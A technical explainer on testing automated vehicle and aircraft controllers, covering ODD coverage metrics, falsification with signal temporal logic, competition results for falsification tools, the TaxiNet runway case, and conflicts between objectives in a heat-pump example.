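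Suppose the ODD excludes level 4 of rain, water, temperature and wind. A tester can check each of these four limits with one run just inside it, one just outside it and one that crosses it, so twelve runs would give 100% coverage.

Each limit can be crossed in 3^3 × 4^4 = 6,912 ways, because the other three limited conditions can each have any of three levels and the four unlimited ones any of four. In the easiest, moderate rain becomes heavy on an empty 10 mph road in daylight, and the car stops. When the same change happens at night on a 40 mph road with another car close behind, the car may have to either stop in traffic or keep driving in heavy rain. A boundary measure that counts these two crossings as equal won't show whether anyone tested the harder one.

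The controller may also fail in conditions well within the limits of its ODD. ISO 34505, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), notes that scenarios at the boundary are more critical for some attributes, but that attributes inside the ODD can also cause risks.

In this example, heavy rain and deep water are both outside the ODD. A test suite could therefore cover 100% of the ODD without including the dangerous combination, even though a sudden storm could expose a car to it.

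### Changes from one condition to another

A suite that ran all 65,536 combinations, with constant weather in each run, would have full coverage of conditions but test no changes between them. *Transition coverage* is the share of listed changes that occurred during the tests.

Each condition can change from any of its four levels to any of the other three, which makes 12 changes per condition and 96 across all eight. Pairing each change with each level of the other seven conditions, one condition at a time, gives 96 × 28 = 2,688 cases, or about 45 hours of simulation. These include rain stopping while deep water remains, and water deepening while another car follows closely. Testing each change with every combination of levels of the other seven conditions would take over 1.5 million cases.

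The measure does not account for how fast conditions change. A 10-centimetre rise in water counts as the same transition whether it takes two minutes or an hour, though a car waiting at a junction could get stuck only in the faster rise. It also covers only one change at a time, so it would miss a sequence in which a dry spell clogs the drains, a storm follows, and the weather then clears while the road is still flooded.

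Testers could add longer sequences to the list, but they have to set a maximum length because otherwise there is no total to calculate a percentage from. De Gelder and colleagues' review describes this problem for a measure that counts distinct sequences of driving manoeuvres. The count may level off as the data grow, but nobody knows at what number it should.

### Conditions set and conditions met

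All these figures can be wrong if testers count the conditions they specified instead of those the car encountered. Suppose the company runs the 1,024-test suite, in which four tests specify the dangerous combination. In one, the car turns off before it reaches the water. In the second, the run reaches its time limit while the car waits at a red light. In the third, the rain begins after the car has passed the dip. In the fourth, the simulator shows water to the cameras but gives it no depth. Testers counting from the specifications would report 100% four-way coverage, even though the car never encountered the dangerous combination.

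A useful log therefore records four things for each run:

- the conditions the tester specified
- the conditions at the car's position
- what the sensors detected
- how the controller responded

A condition should count as tested if it was present during the run, whether or not the controller responded to it. If a tester counted only the runs in which the controller responded to floodwater, the figures would omit a car that drove into a flood without detecting it, which is the failure the test was meant to find. To check whether the water affected the controller at all, the tester can repeat the run without the water and compare the controller's actions.

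ISO 34505 requires testers to make this kind of comparison after a run, between the test they specified and the one that took place. It also has requirements for checking whether a simulation was valid and how likely the tested situation is in reality. It describes ways to measure how far the tests cover the system's requirements, its operational domain and the test criteria. For example, a run through the flood that checks only for collisions would cover the conditions but not the requirement to stop before the water.

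The standard's section on measuring coverage from completed tests contains recommendations, whereas its other sections on evaluation after a test contain requirements. To claim compliance, a company must meet each requirement or justify an exception, but it apparently doesn't have to follow the recommendations on coverage.

On real roads, nobody specifies the conditions, so software has to identify them from the recordings. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) presents a method for sorting recorded drives into classes and measuring how many classes they cover. If the software relies on the car's own sensors, the coverage figures will leave out any water the sensors missed. An independent source, such as a depth gauge where the road dips, would avoid this problem.

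De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, ask two questions about recorded scenarios: whether they cover the relevant parts of the ODD, and whether they cover what is in the recordings. For the first, they attach tags such as "truck" or "changing lane left" to each scenario and calculate:

tag coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of scenario categories)

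N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and n is how many examples the tester wants of each. The sum runs over every tag and category.

De Gelder and colleagues tried this coverage measure on drone footage of over 40,000 kilometres of driving on German motorways. With 10 scenario categories, such as a vehicle cutting in, and 18 tags, coverage was 100% for n = 10. All 18 tags describe vehicles and their movements, so the 100% does not measure coverage of rain or light. They chose the tags only as an illustration and advise deriving tags from the operational design domain (ODD).

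For the second question, they measured the share of moments in the recordings that belonged to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the other moments, no surrounding vehicle matched any of the 10 categories. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", where the ego vehicle is the one under study, would raise the figure to 100%. The two categories "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would also be enough to reach 100%. The measure is therefore useful for finding moments that deserve a closer look, but a score of 100% may mean only that the categories are broad.

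They also measured what share of the relevant nearby vehicles appeared in a scenario, and for how much of the relevant time those vehicles appeared. Applying the time measure to a flood scenario could reveal runs that end before the car has stopped or entered the water.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Critics object that a suite can have high coverage without finding more faults. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of five programs with 128 planted faults, in which base-choice testing found as many faults as methods designed to cover every pair, with fewer tests. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and find more faults, but they might find more because they contain more tests, so a fair comparison would keep the number of tests equal.

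For neural networks, the dispute is mostly about measures of what happens inside the network. *Neuron coverage* is the share of artificial neurons that at least one test activates. It is adapted from conventional software testing, where engineers measure the share of a program's code that the tests have run. Supporters argue that a neuron no test has activated might hide a fault, just as an untested line of code could.

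Cheng and colleagues doubt that neuron coverage helps much, because engineers cannot assign a meaning to a single neuron in advance. Suppose daytime pictures activate 95 of a network's 100 neurons. A picture of a flooded road at night might activate only neurons that the daytime pictures had already activated. Neuron coverage would then stay at 95%, even though the picture was the first to show the dangerous condition. A meaningless pattern might activate the last five neurons and raise coverage to 100%.

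Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers on using coverage to test neural networks. They say the approach assumes that more coverage makes finding errors more likely, and they list the relationship between internal coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Neuron coverage may still help a search program produce varied inputs, but it is weak evidence that a controller can handle floods. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (2021) notes that measures of code structure may not apply to neural networks, and uses combinations of inputs instead.

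*Parameter coverage*, an internal measure that de Gelder and colleagues describe in their review, is more relevant to conflicts between objectives. It suits controllers that choose actions using explicit rules and penalties. A scenario covers a parameter if changing the parameter's value by a set amount changes the result. In the flood example, one parameter might be the penalty for stopping on a fast road. Doubling it might make no difference on an empty 20 mph road. If doubling it makes the car drive into the water instead of stopping, the scenario has tested how the controller weighs the danger of stopping against the danger of the water. A large network trained end to end may have no such parameter.

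The best argument for measuring coverage is that it shows what has not been tested. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* points out that nobody has shown the software to be correct for untested combinations, even if testing them would reveal no faults. If coverage is 0% for deep water on fast roads at night, there is no direct evidence about those conditions, but a single easy test could be enough to report 100%. An assessor can therefore learn more from the list of gaps than from the overall percentage.

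There is no agreed figure for sufficient testing. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) describes how to judge whether coverage is adequate as an active area of research, and cites a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed statistically and the number that computers can run.

In *A Scenario-Based Test Selection and Scoring Methodology*, O'Malley (2023) warns that a developer who knows the test scenarios in advance can prepare a vehicle for them, making it look safer than it is. He proposes a standard set for comparing vehicles and a second, partly random set that developers cannot anticipate. An assessor can easily generate the second set from a covering array by shuffling the four levels of each condition in the 32-test design and drawing new exact values within each level. The new suite still covers every pair, but the developer can't know which 32 combinations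 it will contain.

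## Searching automatically for conditions that break the controller

*Falsification* is an automated search for a *counterexample*, a concrete scenario in which the controller violates a requirement. It uses the result of each test to choose the next. A covering array fixes every test in advance, so if the car stops only just short of the water in one test, the remaining tests stay the same. Pass or fail results alone give little guidance on which test to run next, so falsification also needs to measure how close each passing run came to failing.

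### Turning a requirement into a number

Engineers usually write the requirement in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Suppose an aircraft taxiing along a runway must stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline for 30 seconds. If d is its distance from the centreline in metres, the requirement is:

G[0,30] (d ≤ 1.5)

G stands for "globally" and means that the statement in brackets must hold at every moment from 0 to 30 seconds. Its counterpart F means that the statement must hold at least once.

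The *robustness value* of a run measures how far the run was from violating the requirement. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules for calculating it:

- A comparison such as d ≤ 1.5 has the value 1.5 − d.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- G takes the smallest value in the time interval, and F takes the largest.

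A positive result means that the run met the requirement, and a negative one means that it did not. Here are two invented runs:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance d (m) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Run A, 1.5 − d | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Run B, distance d (m) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
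| Run B, 1.5 − d | 1.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The smallest margin in run A is 0.4, so the aircraft passed with 40 centimetres to spare. Run B has a robustness value of −0.6, because at its worst the aircraft was 60 centimetres beyond the limit.

The rules also work for nested statements. If the aircraft starts well off the centreline, a fairer requirement is that it gets to within 1.5 metres of it within 10 seconds and then stays there, written F[0,10] G (d ≤ 1.5). If its distances at the same seven times are 6.0, 3.5, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6, 1.3 and 0.9 metres, the smallest margin from 0 seconds to the end is −4.5. From 5 seconds it is −2.0, and from 10 seconds it is 0.2. F takes the largest of these, so the run passes with a value of 0.2.

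A single score does not show how long the aircraft was outside the limit. An aircraft that drifts to 1.6 metres scores −0.1 whether it stays there for one second or twenty. Readings taken every five seconds would also miss a brief swerve between them.

For the flooded road, the requirement might be that the car never enters water deeper than 5 centimetres. A value based on depth would be the same for every run in which the car stayed dry, whether it stopped 20 metres from the water or 20 centimetres. A value based on the distance to the water's edge would differ between those runs and guide a search towards the near miss.

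### Choosing the next test

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, set out the basic loop:

1. Propose a set of conditions, using the conditions and robustness values of all earlier runs.
2. Simulate the controller in those conditions.
3. Calculate the robustness value.
4. Stop if it is negative or the budget of simulations has run out. Otherwise go back to step 1.

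The search needs only the simulation's inputs and outputs, so the controller can be a page of hand-written rules or a large neural network. Breach and S-TaLiRo are established tools for running the search on models built in Simulink, an engineering program common in industry. VerifAI, the toolkit from Dreossi and colleagues, connects the search to robotics simulators and to scenarios written in Scenic.

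Suppose the search can vary only the time of day at which the aircraft taxis. Runs at 9 am, noon and 3 pm give values of 0.9, 1.1 and 0.3. A *hill-climbing* method then tries conditions near those that gave the lowest value so far. It tries 4 pm and gets 0.5, then tries 2.30 pm and gets −0.2, which is a counterexample after five runs. But if the afternoon values had never dropped below 0.2, the method could have used all its remaining runs around 3 pm and never tested dawn, even if the aircraft would have failed every run there.

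The methods differ mainly in how they choose the next conditions to test. *Random sampling* ignores earlier results, which keeps it from getting stuck on afternoon conditions but also prevents it from testing more conditions close to a near miss. A *Halton sequence* also ignores earlier results, but it spreads the tests more evenly than random sampling does.

*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model, usually a *Gaussian process*, to the test results. It chooses the next test using the model's predicted result for each untested condition and the uncertainty of that prediction. After tests at 9 am, noon and 3 pm, the prediction for dawn would be very uncertain, so the search might test dawn next even though the controller did well at 9 am. The model assumes that similar conditions give similar results, so its predictions can be wrong for a controller that switches abruptly from one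 behaviour to another, for example at a set depth of water.

A *surrogate model* is a fast approximation of a slow simulation. ARIsTEO is a tool for simulations that take hours. It builds a surrogate from a few runs of the full simulation, searches the surrogate for a failure and then checks whether that failure also occurs in the full simulation. If it doesn't, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the surrogate and searches again.

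*Reinforcement learning* trains a program to choose test inputs step by step during the run, rewarding it for moving the controller towards a violation. This suits changing weather. The program could learn to make the rain heavier just as the car commits to crossing the dip, which a tester who sets constant rain would never try. With enough cars on the road, some will by chance meet a cloudburst at the worst moment. *DeepQTest* (2023) combines reinforcement learning with real-world weather data to test driving systems.

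A *language model* can also propose conditions to test, because it can read the requirement and the names of the inputs. A search can also try to increase coverage instead of looking for low robustness values. In that approach, which Guo and colleagues survey for neural networks, software repeatedly alters inputs that increase coverage.

### When one signal hides another

Many requirements combine quantities with different units. Suppose a car must drive at no more than 5 km/h whenever the water is deeper than 50 millimetres. Logically, this requires that the water is at most 50 millimetres deep or the speed is at most 5 km/h. The robustness value of an "or" statement is the larger of its parts' values, so at each moment it is the larger of 50 − depth and 5 − speed.

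On a dry road at 64 km/h, the two parts are 50 and −59, so the value is 50. If the engineer measures depth in metres instead, the same run scores 0.05. A search would then treat a dry road as a very near miss, and adding 4 centimetres of water would lower the value by only 0.04.

Zhang and colleagues call this the *scale problem*. Their example requires a car's speed to be above 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The value is the larger of 4,000 − engine speed and car speed − 20. At 2,500 rpm, a car travelling at 60 and a car travelling at 25 both have a value of 1,500, though the slower car is much closer to violating the speed condition. Slowing the car down therefore doesn't lower the value, so the search will raise the engine speed instead. The easiest way to do that is full throttle, which also makes the car faster and so moves it away from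 a violation.

Rescaling each signal helps if the engineer chooses the scale carefully. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) has an example in which the robustness value is 45 and comes from a speed signal whose margin can be at most 50. Dividing by the largest possible margin of any signal in the requirement, which is 2,100 for the engine, turns the 45 into about 0.02 and makes the run look like a near miss. Dividing by the speed signal's own maximum gives 0.9, which correctly shows that the run was far from a violation.

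Zhang and colleagues' method works on one part of the requirement at a time instead of combining the parts' values. In each round it picks a part and tries to lower its value. It returns more often to parts where this has worked, measuring progress against each part's own earlier values. Changing the units made almost no difference to the results, and the method did better than Breach on benchmarks from earlier work.

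### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare falsification tools each year in ARCH-COMP, a competition for software that tests and verifies computer-controlled physical systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for eight tools. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, each with at most 1,500 simulations. The teams ran the tools on their own machines, and Khandait re-ran the reported counterexamples where the checking software allowed it.

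The contest's benchmark models include a car's automatic transmission, a line of five cars following one another, a pacemaker and a steam condenser, but none involves weather. The inputs are signals such as throttle and brake, which can change only at set times in the more restricted version of the contest.

This table gives the average number of simulations before a violation in that version for five ways of making proposals. Where fewer than ten trials succeeded, the number of successes follows the average.

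| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO (surrogate) | Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian) | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | GLLMPro (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed below 120 for 20 seconds | No success | No success | 1,132; 5 of 10 | 31 | 1 |
| AT2: engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 19 | 22 | 14 | 21 | 1 |
| AT53: no shift out of third gear within 2.5 seconds of entering it | 1.5 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 13 | 1.7 |
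| AT54: the same for fourth gear | 48 | 31 | 37 | 23 | 161 |
| AT6b: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 | 472 | 982; 4 of 10 | 782; 6 of 10 | 53 | 317; 9 of 10 |
| CC5: a timing rule for the gaps between the five cars | 37 | 33 | 32 | 4.5 | 251; 7 of 10 |

Random sampling is a strong baseline. With restricted inputs, it found violations of 15 of the 29 requirements in all ten trials, but it never found a violation of eight others. On an easy requirement such as AT53, an elaborate search can do almost no better than random sampling.

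Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, and the table shows why picking one would be hard. CRLFal did well on all six of these requirements, but it has no results for some of the other models, such as a neural network that holds a magnet in the air. Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, had to split one budget of 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements, and its figures date from 2025. The FlexiFal team set some of their tool's parameters by trial and error. An engineer who wants to test a car on flooded roads cannot use these rankings to choose a tool.

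### Why the language model succeeded at once

On AT1, GLLMPro found a violation in its first simulation in all ten trials, while random sampling found none in any of its ten. GLLMPro gives a language model (OpenAI's GPT-5 in these trials) the requirement, a description of the inputs and the results so far, and prompts it for new inputs to try. The prompts kept the original signal names, and a model given the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed" can infer how to make a car go too fast before it receives any results.

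Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues measured how much this information helps, using LLM-Falsifier, their tool that takes the same general approach. In their version of AT1, each input has seven throttle settings and three brake settings over 50 seconds. When the prompt listed these only by number, a small GPT-5 model needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one of ten trials. When the prompt named the signals and stated the requirement, the model succeeded in every trial and needed 1.4 simulations on average. Another model's written reasoning for AT1 began, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

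The violation occurs when several settings are near the extremes of their ranges at once. With the brake off, full throttle at the first three settings and no throttle afterwards takes the car to 119.6 within the 20 seconds, just under the limit. Full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2. If five particular settings out of the ten had to be within the most extreme tenth of their range, only one random input in 100,000 would qualify, and a trial of 1,500 simulations would have a 1.5% chance of finding one.

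Knowing what to aim for was not enough for another tool, ATheNA, which failed to break AT1 in all ten trials despite a hand-written hint that rewarded high throttle and low brake. ATheNA moves toward such extremes through many small changes and probably never got close enough. A language model can propose a throttle of 100 and a brake of 0 straight away, but so can a much simpler program that tries every combination of the settings' lowest and highest values. Ten settings have 2^10 = 1,024 such combinations, and running all of them would have broken the LLM-Falsifier version of AT1 within a budget of 1,500 runs. A tester could run the extremes of weather settings in the same way, with little computation, before starting a search.

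Language models do worse when the names give little guidance. GLLMPro took more than three times as many simulations as random sampling on AT54. Gears change in whole steps, so the robustness value often stays the same from one proposal to the next and doesn't show the model which direction to search. Extra information can also make results worse. On CC5, LLM-Falsifier's small model succeeded in all ten trials when the prompt contained only numbers, but in five when it also included the names and the requirement.

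LLM-Falsifier still matched or beat the best tool from the 2025 competition on 14 of 21 requirements. It needed fewer simulations on 12 of those and tied on the other two. Fewer simulations did not necessarily mean less time, because the strongest model took 82 seconds per proposal on the transmission problems. The benchmarks are public, and some date from 2015, so a language model's training data may have included material about them. That matters little for AT1, which anyone who has driven a car could solve, but it makes the harder results less certain.

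A language model given inputs called "rain", "blocked drain" and "following car" would probably suggest a deep flood on its first attempt, as would experts in a workshop. Other failures are harder to guess from the names of the inputs. Dreossi and colleagues used VerifAI to vary the positions of cones and a broken-down car, the colour of that car, and the speed and reaction time of an approaching self-driving car. The search found that the neural network could not detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the self-driving car changed lanes too late and crashed. A numerical search can find such a failure even if nobody suspects it, as long as someone has included colour among the variables.

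### TaxiNet: a runway, a camera and the afternoon sun

The fullest published example of searching over weather and light is a 2020 test of TaxiNet, an experimental system for taxiing aircraft that Boeing had developed as part of a US defence research programme. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its angle to it. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

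*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team from Boeing and the University of California, Berkeley tested the system with VerifAI and a flight simulator. Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data.

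They wrote the conditions as a Scenic program with six variables:

| Variable | Range |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None in two-thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% of the simulator's maximum |
| Position across the runway | Up to 8 metres either side of the centreline |
| Position along the runway | 0 to 2,000 metres |
| Direction | Up to 30 degrees off |

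When it rained, the program allowed only the cloud types that can produce rain. Because many runs started far from the centreline, the researchers used the weaker requirement from earlier, which gives the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of it. They chose the ranges so that the aircraft could always do this. Each run lasted 30 seconds.

In this first search, the researchers drew more than 4,000 runs at random. The aircraft met the requirement in only 55.2% of them and left the runway in 9.1%. Failures were so common that the researchers didn't need an optimiser to find them, but explaining them was harder.

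VerifAI had stored the conditions and robustness value of every run, so the researchers plotted the values against each variable. TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the painted lines.

At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. Brightness could not explain the poor result at 2 pm, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. In the images, the researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. The shadow was much fainter under cloud.

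To test this explanation, they kept the sky clear and the aircraft's starting position fixed, and varied only the time of day. They ran each simulation twice, once normally and once with shadows switched off. The results fluctuated sharply through the afternoon in the normal runs, but these fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off.

This is much stronger evidence than the plots alone because it changes only the suspected cause. It also shows why a tester should keep the passing runs. A search that stopped at its first counterexample might have returned a clear afternoon at 2 pm, and that one run could not have shown whether the time, the sky or the starting position caused the failure.

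To find which part of the system was at fault, the researchers also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and direction instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the failures came from the network's estimates rather than the steering.

The researchers then retrained the network in three ways, using the same number of images as Boeing had:

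| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time and cloud, but even with the last version, the aircraft typically strayed several metres at the crossing. That version also did worse on the rest of the runway than the other two retrained versions.

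An optimiser was useful at this stage. The researchers tested the first retrained network using *cross-entropy sampling*, which draws conditions at random and gradually shifts the odds towards those that produce failures. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler was placing 79% of its starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, close to the crossing.

Retraining on the failures did not reliably help. The researchers took the network that passed 82% of runs and trained it further with 20% more images. Ordinary extra images raised the pass rate to 85%. Images from the conditions that cross-entropy sampling had picked out left it at 82%, and images from around the crossing lowered it to 73%. A developer who retrains on each counterexample may therefore make the controller worse elsewhere, and has to rerun the old tests as well as the new ones.

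All these percentages depend on the mix of conditions in the Scenic program, and the networks were retrained on the same mix used to test them. The program varied the time of day but not the date. In December the noon sun is lower and shadows are longer than in June, so a seasonal test would need to vary the date too. Fremont and colleagues point out that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype never meant for service.

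### Searches over weather since 2025

Recent work has moved from finding single failures to mapping where failures begin. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) present ALONSO in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*. It looks for the boundary between weather in which a vehicle detector works well enough and weather in which it does not. They edited 7,481 street images to add fog, darkness, rain, falling snow or snow on the ground, each at nine levels. Three kinds of weather together give 9^3 = 729 combinations of levels.

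ALONSO fits a Gaussian process to the detector's F1 scores, then tests whichever combination of conditions should settle the most doubtful cases. The F1 score falls when the detector misses vehicles or reports ones that are not there, and the pass mark was 0.65. On average, ALONSO needed 69.3 of the 729 tests to find the boundary between passing and failing accurately.

The boundaries differed greatly between detectors. YOLO11s had the best score of three detectors in clear weather, at 0.782, but its score fell to 0.643 in medium fog and full darkness, where it was the only one to fail. When Li and colleagues used one detector's boundary to predict another's results, the error rate rose from 0.95% to 34.5%. A company that replaces its detector therefore needs to repeat the search, even if the new detector is better in clear weather.

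The boundary also depends on the scene. For a new view on a road that ALONSO already had data from, its predictions were right for 78% of weather conditions before any tests of that view, and for 82% after four tests. An 18% error rate is still high for a safety decision. The experiments test only detection, so they do not show whether a car that detects a vehicle in fog will brake in time. The edits also never combine rain with falling snow, so they leave out sleet.

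Closed-loop driving tests usually treat weather more crudely. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents a method that predicts when a driving system is about to misbehave and concentrates simulations around those moments. This can save a lot of computing time, since simulating variations from every second of each drive took about 43 days. But the simulations used one fixed weather setting, with cloud, fog, rain and wet roads. The sun was 45 degrees above the horizon, too high to produce the glare that blinds a camera at dusk.

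Using an optimiser to search for failures is worth the trouble only once failures have become rare, because a planned set of tests will expose a controller that fails often. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tests a neural network that had learned to drive stunts and appears highly reliable in the conditions it trained in. Training typically uses one road surface and one starting state. The researchers worked out from the physics of the manoeuvre which conditions could make the controller fail, and varied those across 1,152 simulated trials. In only 16.9% of trials did the controller complete the stunt and hand back a car that was still recoverable.

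A long list of counterexamples needs sorting, whatever method produced it. Dreossi and colleagues note that searches guided by earlier results tend to produce similar failures. Fifty failed runs in fog may therefore have one cause. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) groups missed pedestrians by shared features, such as fog or the small size of children, so that engineers can address a whole group at once. For fog, they could retrain the detector or exclude dense fog from the operational design domain.

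### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no counterexample is weak evidence that none exists. In the competition, random sampling found no violation on the restricted version of AT1 over ten trials, using up to 15,000 simulations, whereas GLLMPro found one on its first attempt.

Finding no violation with a good optimiser is only slightly more reassuring than finding none with random sampling. For example, one requirement is that the pressure in a steam condenser must stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a run. In 2026, every tool that reported results for this requirement failed to find a violation in any of its ten trials. A year earlier, FReaK, a tool that did not enter in 2026, had found one in all ten of its trials, after an average of 45 simulations. An assessor who saw only the 2026 results might have concluded that the condenser's controller was safe.

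Testers who find no failures should therefore report which search method they used, how many simulations they ran and what ranges of conditions they covered. They can also plant a known fault in the controller, such as ignoring water at night, and check that the search finds it. If the search misses it, finding no other faults is weak evidence that there are none. Some tools also estimate how much of the range of conditions could still contain failures. Part-X, a method within Ψ-TaLiRo, does this by dividing the range into smaller regions.

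### When the search finds impossible weather

An optimiser lowers the robustness value in any way the tester allows, including with impossible weather. The formula for the water depth in the dip rules out a deep flood at the start of a light shower, as the TaxiNet program ruled out rain from a clear sky.

The search will still tend towards the worst combination of the remaining conditions. On the flooded road, that is 100 millimetres of rain an hour for two hours, a drain that is 90% blocked, no street lights and another car one second behind. This combination is possible, but it may be so rare that engineers would reasonably decline to redesign the car for it. Engineers also can't tell from this failure whether the car would cope with an ordinary thunderstorm.

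One remedy is to add a penalty for implausible conditions to the robustness value, which steers the search towards milder ones. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (2020) uses penalties to restrict which counterexamples a search returns. Suppose a run in the extreme storm scores −2 and has a penalty of 3, for a total of 1, while a run in an 11-year storm scores −0.4 with no penalty. The search now ranks the second run first, although its violation is smaller, because it occurs in much more likely weather. Setting the size of the penalty takes judgement, and too large a penalty will confine the search to ordinary weather.

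A tester can also repeat the search, lowering the maximum rainfall rate each time, until it finds no more failures. The storm that caused the last failure is the mildest one known to break the controller, which is more useful to an engineer than the most violent one. For example, a company that suspends its service when rain reaches 50 millimetres an hour would want to know whether that storm is above or below that rate.

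Some failures come from the simulator rather than the controller. *WM-Cov* (2026) deals with simulators that generate driving scenes from descriptions but do not always produce what the tester requested. A request for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. *WM-Cov* therefore separates valid failures from duplicates, invalid scenarios and simulator errors. This checking is more important when an optimiser chooses the scenarios, because it tends to search further around any error that produces crashes.

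Even a valid counterexample in plausible weather does not show that a better controller would have passed. This was clear with TaxiNet, because the aircraft met the requirement once it had its true position. On the flooded road, however, a car may have to either stop in front of a lorry one second behind it or drive into the water. A search that combines both requirements with "and" would return a negative value whichever the car did, as it would for a controller that failed to notice the water. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the best available action could have achieved.

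## Finding the conditions in which objectives conflict

For a heated house, a tester needs only a little arithmetic to work out what the best possible controller could achieve.

### A house at −12 °C

This example uses invented numbers. A house loses 0.25 kilowatts of heat for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and its heat pump can supply 8 kilowatts. At full power the pump can maintain a difference of 8 / 0.25 = 32 degrees. The family wants 20 °C indoors, so the house can stay at that temperature indefinitely only if it is −12 °C or warmer outside.

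In colder weather the house cools slowly, because its walls and floors store heat. If it stores 5 kilowatt-hours per degree, the indoor temperature after t hours is:

T(t) = T∞ + (T₀ − T∞) × e^(−t/20)

T₀ is the starting temperature, and the 20 is 5 / 0.25, in hours. T∞ is the temperature the house would eventually reach, equal to the heat supply divided by 0.25, plus the outdoor temperature. At −16 °C outside with the pump at full power, T∞ is 16 °C. A house that starts at 20 °C is at 19.0 °C after six hours and 16.1 °C after three days, so a test of a single cold night would barely reveal the problem.

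Tests at −11 °C and −13 °C are more useful than tests at −5 °C, where almost any controller passes, or at −25 °C, where every controller eventually fails. At −11 °C the pump has only a quarter of a kilowatt to spare, so a controller that wastes heat will fail. At −13 °C no controller can hold 20 °C for long, so the test shows what the controller gives up, for example by letting the bedrooms cool or by switching on an expensive electric heater.

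### A power cap and a forecast

Suppose the heat pump delivers 2.5 kilowatts of heat per kilowatt of electricity, and the grid operator limits the house to 2 kilowatts of electricity between 5 and 8 pm. The pump can then supply only 5 kilowatts of heat, enough to keep the house 20 degrees warmer than the air outside. During those hours, a house that starts at 20 °C will cool whenever the outside temperature is below freezing.

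Preheating can make up for most of the shortfall. At −6 °C, a house that enters the capped period at 20 °C drops to 19.2 °C by 8 pm. To finish at 20 °C, it has to start at 21 °C, and the pump needs three and a half hours at full power to add that degree. The controller therefore needs a forecast of the cold evening by about 1.30 pm. If the forecast arrives at 4 pm, the house can reach only 20.3 °C by 5 pm, and it drops to 19.4 °C by 8 pm.

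| Limits on the heat pump | Coldest weather in which the house can stay at 20 °C |
|---|---|
| No power cap | −12 °C |
| Evening cap, no preheating | 0 °C |
| Evening cap, preheating all day | −9.6 °C |

The last row assumes that the cold lasts for days, with the same cap every evening and the pump at full power the rest of the time. Between 0 and −9.6 °C, the result depends on the forecast and how well the controller uses it. Below −9.6 °C, the controller has to violate either the cap or the temperature requirement. A tester would want cases on both sides of this threshold, which appears in neither the weather records nor the heat pump's manual. A real heat pump delivers less heat in colder weather, which would raise the threshold.

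### What the best possible controller could do

The same method works for any controller if the tester can calculate a *best-achievable baseline*, the highest robustness value that any sequence of actions could have produced in that weather:

| Best achievable value | Controller's value | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The controller passed |
| Positive | Negative | The controller chose badly or lacked information |
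| Negative | Negative | The requirements conflicted, and the tester should look at what the controller gave up |
| Negative | Positive | The baseline is wrong |

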